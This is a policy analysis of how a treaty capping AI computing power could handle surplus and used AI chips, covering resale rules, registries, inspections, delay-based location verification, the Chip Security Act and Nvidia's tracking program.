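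The ban on transfers in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been tested the longest. The treaty's nuclear-armed members promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea withdrew, and all four acquired nuclear weapons. None of them is known to have received a finished weapon from a treaty member, so the ban on transfers held better than the wider effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. This is only modest encouragement for a ban on chip sales, because governments guard their warheads closely, while thousands of companies own AI chips and can sell them.

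Each capped state would have to pass laws that bind those companies, as the United States has done for earlier treaties. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol's ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States could enforce a chip ban through its existing export rules, but it would have to extend them to countries like Germany if those countries stayed outside the cap.

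A ban on sales to outsiders would cost sellers the difference between an outsider's offer and the best offer from a buyer under the cap. That difference could be large, since other capped states might have no room for more chips, and smugglers would stand to earn it. The MIRI draft lists sanctions, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military action against anyone developing dangerously advanced AI, but a threat of force over a few hundred smuggled A100s would not be credible.

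### Consent before each resale

A treaty could require buyers of exported chips to get permission before passing them on. The US Arms Export Control Act imposes this requirement on foreign governments that buy American weapons. Germany has a similar rule, which it used in 2022 to stop Estonia from sending old howitzers to Ukraine.

Requiring consent for transfers is more flexible than a ban because chips can still move between trusted users. But consent works best when the buyer is a government that wants to buy more weapons later and so has a reason to keep its promises. A small trading company has less reason to keep them because it can sell a shipment of chips and close down.

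US export law already requires permission for many resales of A100s and H100s abroad, yet smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China. Most of those chips were probably new, but the smuggling suggests that a treaty rule requiring consent for resales would fail without far more inspectors than the United States has had in Asia.

### Destroying old chips to buy new ones

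Since 2015, Germany has applied a "new for old" rule to exports of small arms. A government that buys German rifles to replace old ones must promise to destroy the old ones. The Washington Naval Treaty similarly required a navy to scrap an old battleship once it had completed the replacement. The repair exception in US export rules already applies a limited version of this requirement to defective chips.

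A rule that made buyers destroy old chips before receiving new ones would have to compare the chips' performance. Like a ceiling on the number of chips, a one-for-one exchange would do little to limit computing power. Under a performance-based rule, Nvidia could deliver a B200 only after the buyer had produced destruction certificates for about eight A100s. Regulators would have leverage because buyers want the new chips and a handful of companies design most AI chips.

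The buyer would lose the resale value of those A100s, which could more than double the effective cost of a B200. Many owners would probably keep their A100s and buy fewer new chips. That would also prevent leakage, but it would make the rule unpopular with Nvidia and its customers.

Owners might also buy cheaper chips to destroy and sell their own abroad. By the export-control measure of performance, a B200 equals 18 V100s, which can cost as little as $530 each, so an owner could destroy about $9,500 worth of V100s and export its A100s. Negotiators could prevent this by accepting only chips that the owner had registered before the treaty took effect, or by combining the rule with a ban on exports.

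### Storage, leasing and buy-back

Governments that don't want to destroy working chips could lock them up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place worldwide, according to Scher and colleagues. Their draft agreement would use similar methods for chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Owners would have to switch these chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that they stayed off.

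Storage is easy to reverse, because a state that left the treaty could put its stored chips back into service much faster than it could build new ones. Scher and colleagues note that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if existing chips and the factories that make them were gone. They still prefer to keep chips and monitor them, because they think tracking is feasible and the chips can do useful work.

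A compute cap would make this choice harder. If stored chips counted toward the cap, storing them would not make room for new ones, so few owners would store them. If they did not count, a state could build up a large reserve of computing power while officially staying under the cap.

The draft requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either hand its large clusters over to control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal terms they readily found in past treaties. A state that has decided to leave might refuse to comply.

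If chips were leased instead of sold, the companies using them could not resell them. The US government once leased out nuclear fuel. It owned all enriched uranium and plutonium in the country and leased them to reactor operators until a 1964 law allowed private ownership. If Nvidia leased its chips and took them back when the leases ended, inspectors could focus on checking that chips were returned to Nvidia instead of tracking thousands of private sales. Nvidia might welcome leasing because fewer used chips would compete with its new ones. But leasing would tie up Nvidia's money for years, and cloud companies such as CoreWeave could no longer borrow against the chips. It would also not cover the roughly 20 million AI chips that companies had already shipped by late 2025.

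Governments could offer to buy the surplus chips. The MIRI draft suggests this for working chips and proposes a lower price for broken ones, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. In the United States, the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In the example of a 10% cut, the United States and China would have to get rid of 1.8 million H100e. If the surplus consisted of H100s, buying it at used-server prices would cost about $34 billion to $40 billion. Prices might fall once the cap took effect, but without an export ban the governments would have to match what outsiders offered.

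### Bringing the buyers under the cap

Chips that go to another capped state have not leaked. NATO relied on this principle when it passed surplus tanks to members with room under their ceilings. The MIRI draft uses access to chips as a reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar bargain called the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that met the safety standards of a new international AI agency. A state that failed to meet the standards could regain access by meeting them later. Belfield expects members to support this because they would not want a "compute haven", similar to a tax haven, to undercut their own rules.

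Some buyers might accept inspections without signing the treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips, mainly because Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones.

New members would need caps high enough to cover the chips they received. If the United States and China gave up 1.8 million H100e and new members received them all, inspectors would know where the chips were, but the world's total computing power would not fall. The bargain would also appeal least to a state that wanted the chips for something the treaty prohibited.

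A state could join, collect cheap chips and then leave. Scher and colleagues are much stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. They are fairly relaxed about chip sales between members because they expect a chip's life to be only a few years. But the record of Microsoft's V100s and CoreWeave's A100s suggests that chips often stay useful longer, so a treaty should probably treat a large sale of chips to a new member as a risk lasting most of a decade.

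### Who keeps the register?

A government cannot enforce any of these rules unless it knows who has which chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes a registry in which data center operators record the chips they own and their locations. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique ID and tracking it from the factory to its destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) divides tracking into a registry of what chipmakers produce and sell, and a chain of custody covering everyone who holds the chips afterwards.

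| | Operator registry | Secure Chips Agreement | Production registry and chain of custody | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | data center operators | makers, sellers and resellers | chipmakers, then later holders | governments |
| What it covers | AI chips in data centers | state-of-the-art AI chips | high-performance chips | clusters above 16 H100e |
| What happens at resale | registry records the new owner | parties report the transfer | record follows the chip | 14 days' notice and approval |

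These proposals are not fully independent, because Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from Scher's report with Thiergart.

Belfield's version suits used chips best in one respect, because it requires resellers to report. It also makes the last recorded holder responsible if a chip goes missing. A refurbisher would then have a strong reason to check its customers and might refuse to sell to a company it didn't know. The rule would fail if the last recorded holder were a shell company with no assets.

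Its coverage is a bigger weakness. Belfield limits the agreement to state-of-the-art chips and argues that these are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months. This limit makes sense for stopping outsiders from competing at the frontier, but much less for keeping a fixed dangerous ability away from them, since an A100 can do as much in 2030 as it could in 2020. Under his definition, a chip might drop out of the system just as its owner was ready to sell it. Negotiators could avoid this by fixing a chip's status from the time it leaves the factory until it is destroyed.

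Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These reports could cover a large share of new chips and their first owners. But they would not track chips after a company like Microsoft sold its old servers to a disposition firm, which is when the risk of leakage begins.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates an operator registry as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year to set up. Filling it in would be harder, because millions of chips are already in use and, according to the report, there is no known central record of them. Inspectors would check the entries by looking for a random sample of the registered chips. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing (about 164 in a cluster of 16,384), an inspector who looked for a random sample of 300 would have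 about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95). The method is less useful at a refurbisher's warehouse, where the stock changes every week.

### Is it fair to destroy working chips?

The strictest rules would require destroying chips that people need. Used A100s cost roughly $7,800 to $25,000 per H100e, less than a new B300 server, and a buyer can start with a single chip. A university in a poor country might be able to afford only used chips, and most such buyers would pose no danger.

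Belfield expects his agreement to face the same criticism as the NPT, that it unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as importers that might resent the limits. Poorer countries would have less power to negotiate better terms. The MIRI draft would also give them little say over the rules, because amendments would take effect once the Executive Council agreed. The United States and China could change the treaty without the consent of any other member.

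The NPT promises its members a share of the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. The equivalent for chips would be shared access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that many people can use chips housed in a few places, as cloud customers already do. Under the MIRI draft, owners who had to move their chips to a monitored facility would still own them and could use them remotely. The draft also would not automatically stop non-members from renting chips there.

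Capped states could therefore put surplus chips in shared data centers and offer cheap time on them to poorer countries. Electricity makes up only about 5% of an A100's commercial rent. The 780,000 A100s from the earlier example would use about $545 million of electricity a year if they ran constantly. New B300 servers with the same rated performance would cost nearly $7 billion. Someone would still have to pay for buildings and staff, and find about 620 megawatts of power.

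This is a good answer to the complaint about waste, but only if the cap leaves room for these chips. If they counted toward the host's ceiling, a state already at its limit could not run them. If they had a separate allowance, the ceilings would understate the world's computing power. That might be acceptable in a treaty meant to control how people use chips, but it would defeat one meant to reduce total computing power.

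Renting time in a shared center is a weaker answer to the complaint about power. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban non-members from renting chips if necessary, so a country that relied on a shared center could lose access in a political dispute. A hospital or ministry might also be reluctant to put sensitive data on machines that foreign inspectors monitor. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centers, but poorer countries using a shared center might not get the same treatment.

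Shared access could also give outsiders the abilities the cap was meant to keep from them. Inspectors could block large training runs, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor what people do with finished models. A center could allow only approved models, but researchers would then lose much of the freedom they would have with their own A100s.

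## Can older chips be tracked after they are sold?

Regulators could probably track many used H100s if the owners connected them to a network and cooperated. A100s and V100s are harder to track because Nvidia's current tracking tools do not support them, so someone would usually have to examine them in person. Any chip is hardest to track during a resale, when it is powered off and changing owners.

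### Why records fail at resale

A few large distributors handle many of Nvidia's chips and pass them to a much larger number of small resellers around the world. Tracking every chip through this network would not be feasible, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. That assessment is about new chips. Used chips probably pass through even more hands, because disposition firms, refurbishers and brokers also handle them.

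US export rules require companies to keep records of their transactions, but most don't have to keep an inventory of the chips on site. BIS can look up how many chips a company has received, but that total doesn't go down when chips leave the company. Suppose a Malaysian company imports 1,000 H100s and later sells 400. The export filings still show 1,000. An inspector who found 600 would know 400 were gone, but not whether the company had scrapped them, sold them lawfully or smuggled them.

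Data centers that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS could extend these requirements to other foreign data centers, though it would also need to cover refurbishers' warehouses.

### Documents, inspections and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways to check where chips are, and they think regulators could introduce all six within about a year. The last column of the table is an inference from how each method works.

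| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | What it can show about a chip in storage or switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | low | not invasive | someone recorded its arrival |
| On-site inspection | high | invasive | an object with its serial number is there |
| Fixed video cameras | medium | relatively invasive, during setup | nobody has visibly moved it |
| Video walkthrough | medium | relatively invasive | a label with its serial number is there |
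| Random return request | high | relatively invasive | the owner can still produce it |
| Signal delay | high | not invasive | nothing about its present location |

The ratings are judgments rather than test results. The "high" ratings for return requests and signal delay are the least certain, because regulators have not yet used either method to enforce export controls.

An auditor traces documents by picking a random sample of chips and comparing each chip's license, invoice and purchase order with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving records. This could catch an American company that sold directly to a prohibited buyer, but a smuggler can forge the papers. Once a foreign company has resold the chips, the auditor also needs access to that company's records, which may require help from its government.

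During an on-site inspection, the inspector checks the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against a list of those that should be there. Even without a list, the inspector can notice if a company that has supposedly bought thousands of chips has room for only a few hundred. Prosecutors allege that smugglers have already deceived inspectors, so a matching label is not enough. The inspector should also switch on some of the chips and, where possible, verify their identity cryptographically.

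Inspecting a data center by video costs less than traveling to it. The data center can install fixed cameras, or its staff can carry a camera around while an auditor tells them which racks to open. The auditor can ask them to hold up a code to show that the video is live, but this is less reassuring now that AI can generate convincing video. Fixed cameras are probably more useful for a locked room of retired chips, where nothing should move. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around stored material.

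Return requests look more promising for used chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or another approved office. If an owner of 800 chips had secretly sold 80, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). The owner might fly a chip back from China before the deadline, so BIS could require an established courier whose records show where the parcel came from.

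The requests need not disrupt a data center much. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications found that operators replaced about five a year, or 0.45%. That is far below the 6% annual failure rate that Meta's figures imply, probably because many failures don't require a new chip. The bigger obstacle is that BIS has no registry of serial numbers and current owners, and a treaty would need such a registry too.

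### How signal delay limits a chip's location

Delay-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It works as follows:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware. An ordinary processor in the same server usually relays the messages.
3. The landmark measures the time until the signed reply arrives. It repeats the test, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because network congestion can only make a reply slower.
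4. The landmark converts that time into a maximum distance.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within the distance limits of all of them.

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in glass fiber. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows about 100 kilometers of distance, the figure that *5G CATS* (2026) also uses:

maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

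If a chip in Malaysia answers a landmark in Singapore in 8 milliseconds over fiber, it can be at most 800 kilometers away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel about 1.5 times as fast as light in fiber, but even a radio link would only raise the limit to 1,200 kilometers, so the chip cannot be in Hong Kong.

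The chip could still be in Singapore or parts of Indonesia. That precision may be enough for export controls aimed at China, but not for a compute cap that binds one of these neighbors and not the other. The delay also doesn't show who owns the chip, so it would not change if a capped company sold its servers to an uncapped one in the same building.

A slow reply proves very little, because the owner can add delay deliberately and some networks are slow. Regulators would have to treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate.

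Precision depends on the network and the number of landmarks. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) puts it between 10 and 1,000 kilometers. An unsigned design document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites a test in Europe with 80 landmarks and a median error below 100 kilometers. In another test, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) ruled out 9 of 11 false locations for a data center. These results are encouraging for telling Malaysia from China. But Seoul is only about 50 kilometers from North Korea, a distance that corresponds to half a millisecond of signal delay. A regulator there would need landmarks very close to the chips or another kind of check.

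GPS is more precise, but IAPS reports that someone can fake its signals with equipment costing about $200. GPS signals also may not reach chips inside a data center.

Delay measurements are harder to fake, though not impossible. A regulator has to allow for normal network delays, and an attacker with a fast private line can use that allowance to hide extra distance. If a site is 300 kilometers from the landmark, light takes 3 milliseconds to make the round trip through fiber. If the regulator accepts 8 milliseconds, the chip could be about 500 kilometers farther away and still pass.

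Stealing the key would be worse, because a computer beside the landmark could then respond in place of a chip in another country. A second-hand buyer would have physical access to the chip for years, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with such access might be able to extract the key.

Cost is a weak objection to tracking chips, because even the highest estimate is tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS's earlier report put the total over several years below $1 million, so the estimates are fairly uncertain.

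### What happens when the chip is switched off?

Owners switch off retired chips before selling them, and a chip without power cannot respond to a landmark, so the method stops working just when the risk of leakage rises. The last response shows where the chip was, but the lack of responses afterwards could mean that it is broken, in storage or on its way to China.

Regulators could not investigate every chip that stops reporting. If owners replaced the world's 4.3 million H100s and H200s at the rate found in the supercomputing center's study, about 19,000 would stop reporting each year for ordinary reasons. Closing or refitting a large data center could add thousands more in a week.

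The design document *Location Verification for AI Chips* would require owners to report resales and retirements. Records could still be missing, but an honest owner would have a better reason to report, since chips that stop responding without explanation could prompt an inspection. The new owner would then have to reconnect the chips by a deadline. If the new owner missed it, the regulator would at least know which buyer to question. A return request could cover the period before reconnection, since chips can be sent by courier while powered off.

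### Which generations can prove their identity?

The delay method depends on attestation, in which a chip uses its secret key to prove its identity to a remote computer. Nvidia lists the generations that can do this in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-center chips. The last column comes from Intel (2026), which runs a separate attestation service.

| Chip | Fleet Intelligence can monitor it | Fleet Intelligence can attest it | Intel's service can attest it |
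|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | not listed | not listed | no evidence |
| A100 | not listed | not listed | no evidence |
| H100 | yes | no | yes |
| B200 | yes | yes | yes |

The H100 apparently has the hardware needed for location verification, though Nvidia's own service does not use it for that purpose. Nvidia's location technology will reportedly start with the Blackwell generation. Engineers have built a rudimentary version of delay-based verification on H100s using rented Google servers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

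This is fairly good news for a future compute cap, because the H100 generation will make up much of the surplus in the early 2030s. Regulators would have to act while the first owners still had the chips, since a large cloud company is much easier to find and persuade to install new software than the third buyer of a used server.

The same method probably won't work on an A100 with existing tools. Small manufacturing differences might allow an inspector to recognize an individual chip without a key, and Tee and Happel achieved up to 100% accuracy in small tests of this. But someone would have to record each chip's "fingerprint" before the chip disappeared, and years of use might change it.

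Regulators could also attach a secure device to each old chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developing such a device would take one to two years, and that producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. But inspectors would first have to find the chips through owners' reports, intelligence or whistleblowers. For now, regulators who want to track A100s would have to rely mainly on inspections, return requests and registration.

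### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking for American AI chips abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025, which would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. In June 2026 he offered a longer version as an amendment to the annual defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would give the Commerce Department a year and more choice of methods.

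It covers data-center chips in export-control entries 3A090 and 4A090, and functionally similar products. These include the A100, H100 and B200, but probably not the V100, which is in a different entry.

The tracking requirement applies when someone exports a covered chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country, which would include many resales. For example, if a Malaysian company sold used A100s to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, those chips would need an approved security mechanism.

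Chips inside the United States are exempt, even when they change hands, so the duty would begin only when someone exported them.

The amendment is less clear about chips that are already abroad. It does not seem to require a mechanism for a chip that stays with its present owner, because nobody is exporting or transferring it. The amendment allows Commerce to check the location and ownership of previously exported chips and keep a record of them, but does not require it to, so much would depend on the department's effort and budget.

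Commerce could accept on-site audits, landmark pings or regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. An American company making such statements would have to control the chips' operation, repair and disposal. These statements could work well for an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia, but the company could no longer vouch for the chips after selling them to a local firm.

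The amendment does not direct Commerce to require changes to hardware, so it gives little basis for requiring owners to attach tracking devices to old A100s. Those chips would probably need audits instead. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not say they must be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date of an audit could hide the evidence of a sale.

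In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

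Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, but the H100 prototype supports his case. It is fairer to criticize tracking as untested than as infeasible, since the published experiments are small and did not involve determined smugglers. Neither side's claims establish what regulators could do about A100s.

The industry also worries about trust. Transformer reports that, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, the company denied that they contained "kill switches" or backdoors. Some foreign buyers might choose Huawei's chips to avoid American tracking. Others might look for used A100s, which would increase demand for the chips that are hardest to track. The act would not let the US government disable a chip. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require licenses to operate advanced chips.

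In early December 2026, the act had not yet passed and was part of the same defense bill as the AI Overwatch Act. Congressional leaders had not released the final text, but Eastland reports that negotiators made minimal changes to the chip measures. The June amendment is therefore probably a good guide to the final text, though details could differ. If the bill became law in December and Commerce met the deadline in the June version, the rule would come in December 2027, about a year before the first H100s turned six.

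### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

Nvidia has started to require tracking without waiting for Congress. On November 30, 2026, it said some foreign cloud companies specializing in AI would have to use its Fleet Intelligence service, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The service, introduced in 2025, covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

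The customer installs a small program on each server that reports the chips' condition to Nvidia's cloud service. Blackwell chips can also have their identity and software checked daily. The service can help show where chips are, but Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That article, which relays a Bloomberg report, also says that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enroll to become official Nvidia partners.

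Partners get preferred access to new chips, so they have a good reason to comply. A company that buys only used servers doesn't need Nvidia's approval and could leave the program off. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for breaking the new requirement, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell violators more chips.

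### How many existing chips would new rules miss?

There seems to be no published estimate of the share of chips that can be tracked, but shipment figures allow a rough one. Nvidia had shipped about 10 million AI chips by late 2025, so the 100,000 in the Fleet Intelligence service are about 1% of the total. The roughly 900,000 A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023 are outside the service.

The Chip Security Act would also leave many existing chips untracked at first. Designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips in total by late 2025, and about 72% of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States. If the chips were distributed in the same proportions as computing power, about 14 million would be in the United States and exempt until someone exported them. Another 2 million would be in China, where American officials could not easily enforce the act. The remaining 3.6 million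 or so would be in other countries, and those the act covers might need no tracking until their owners moved or sold them.
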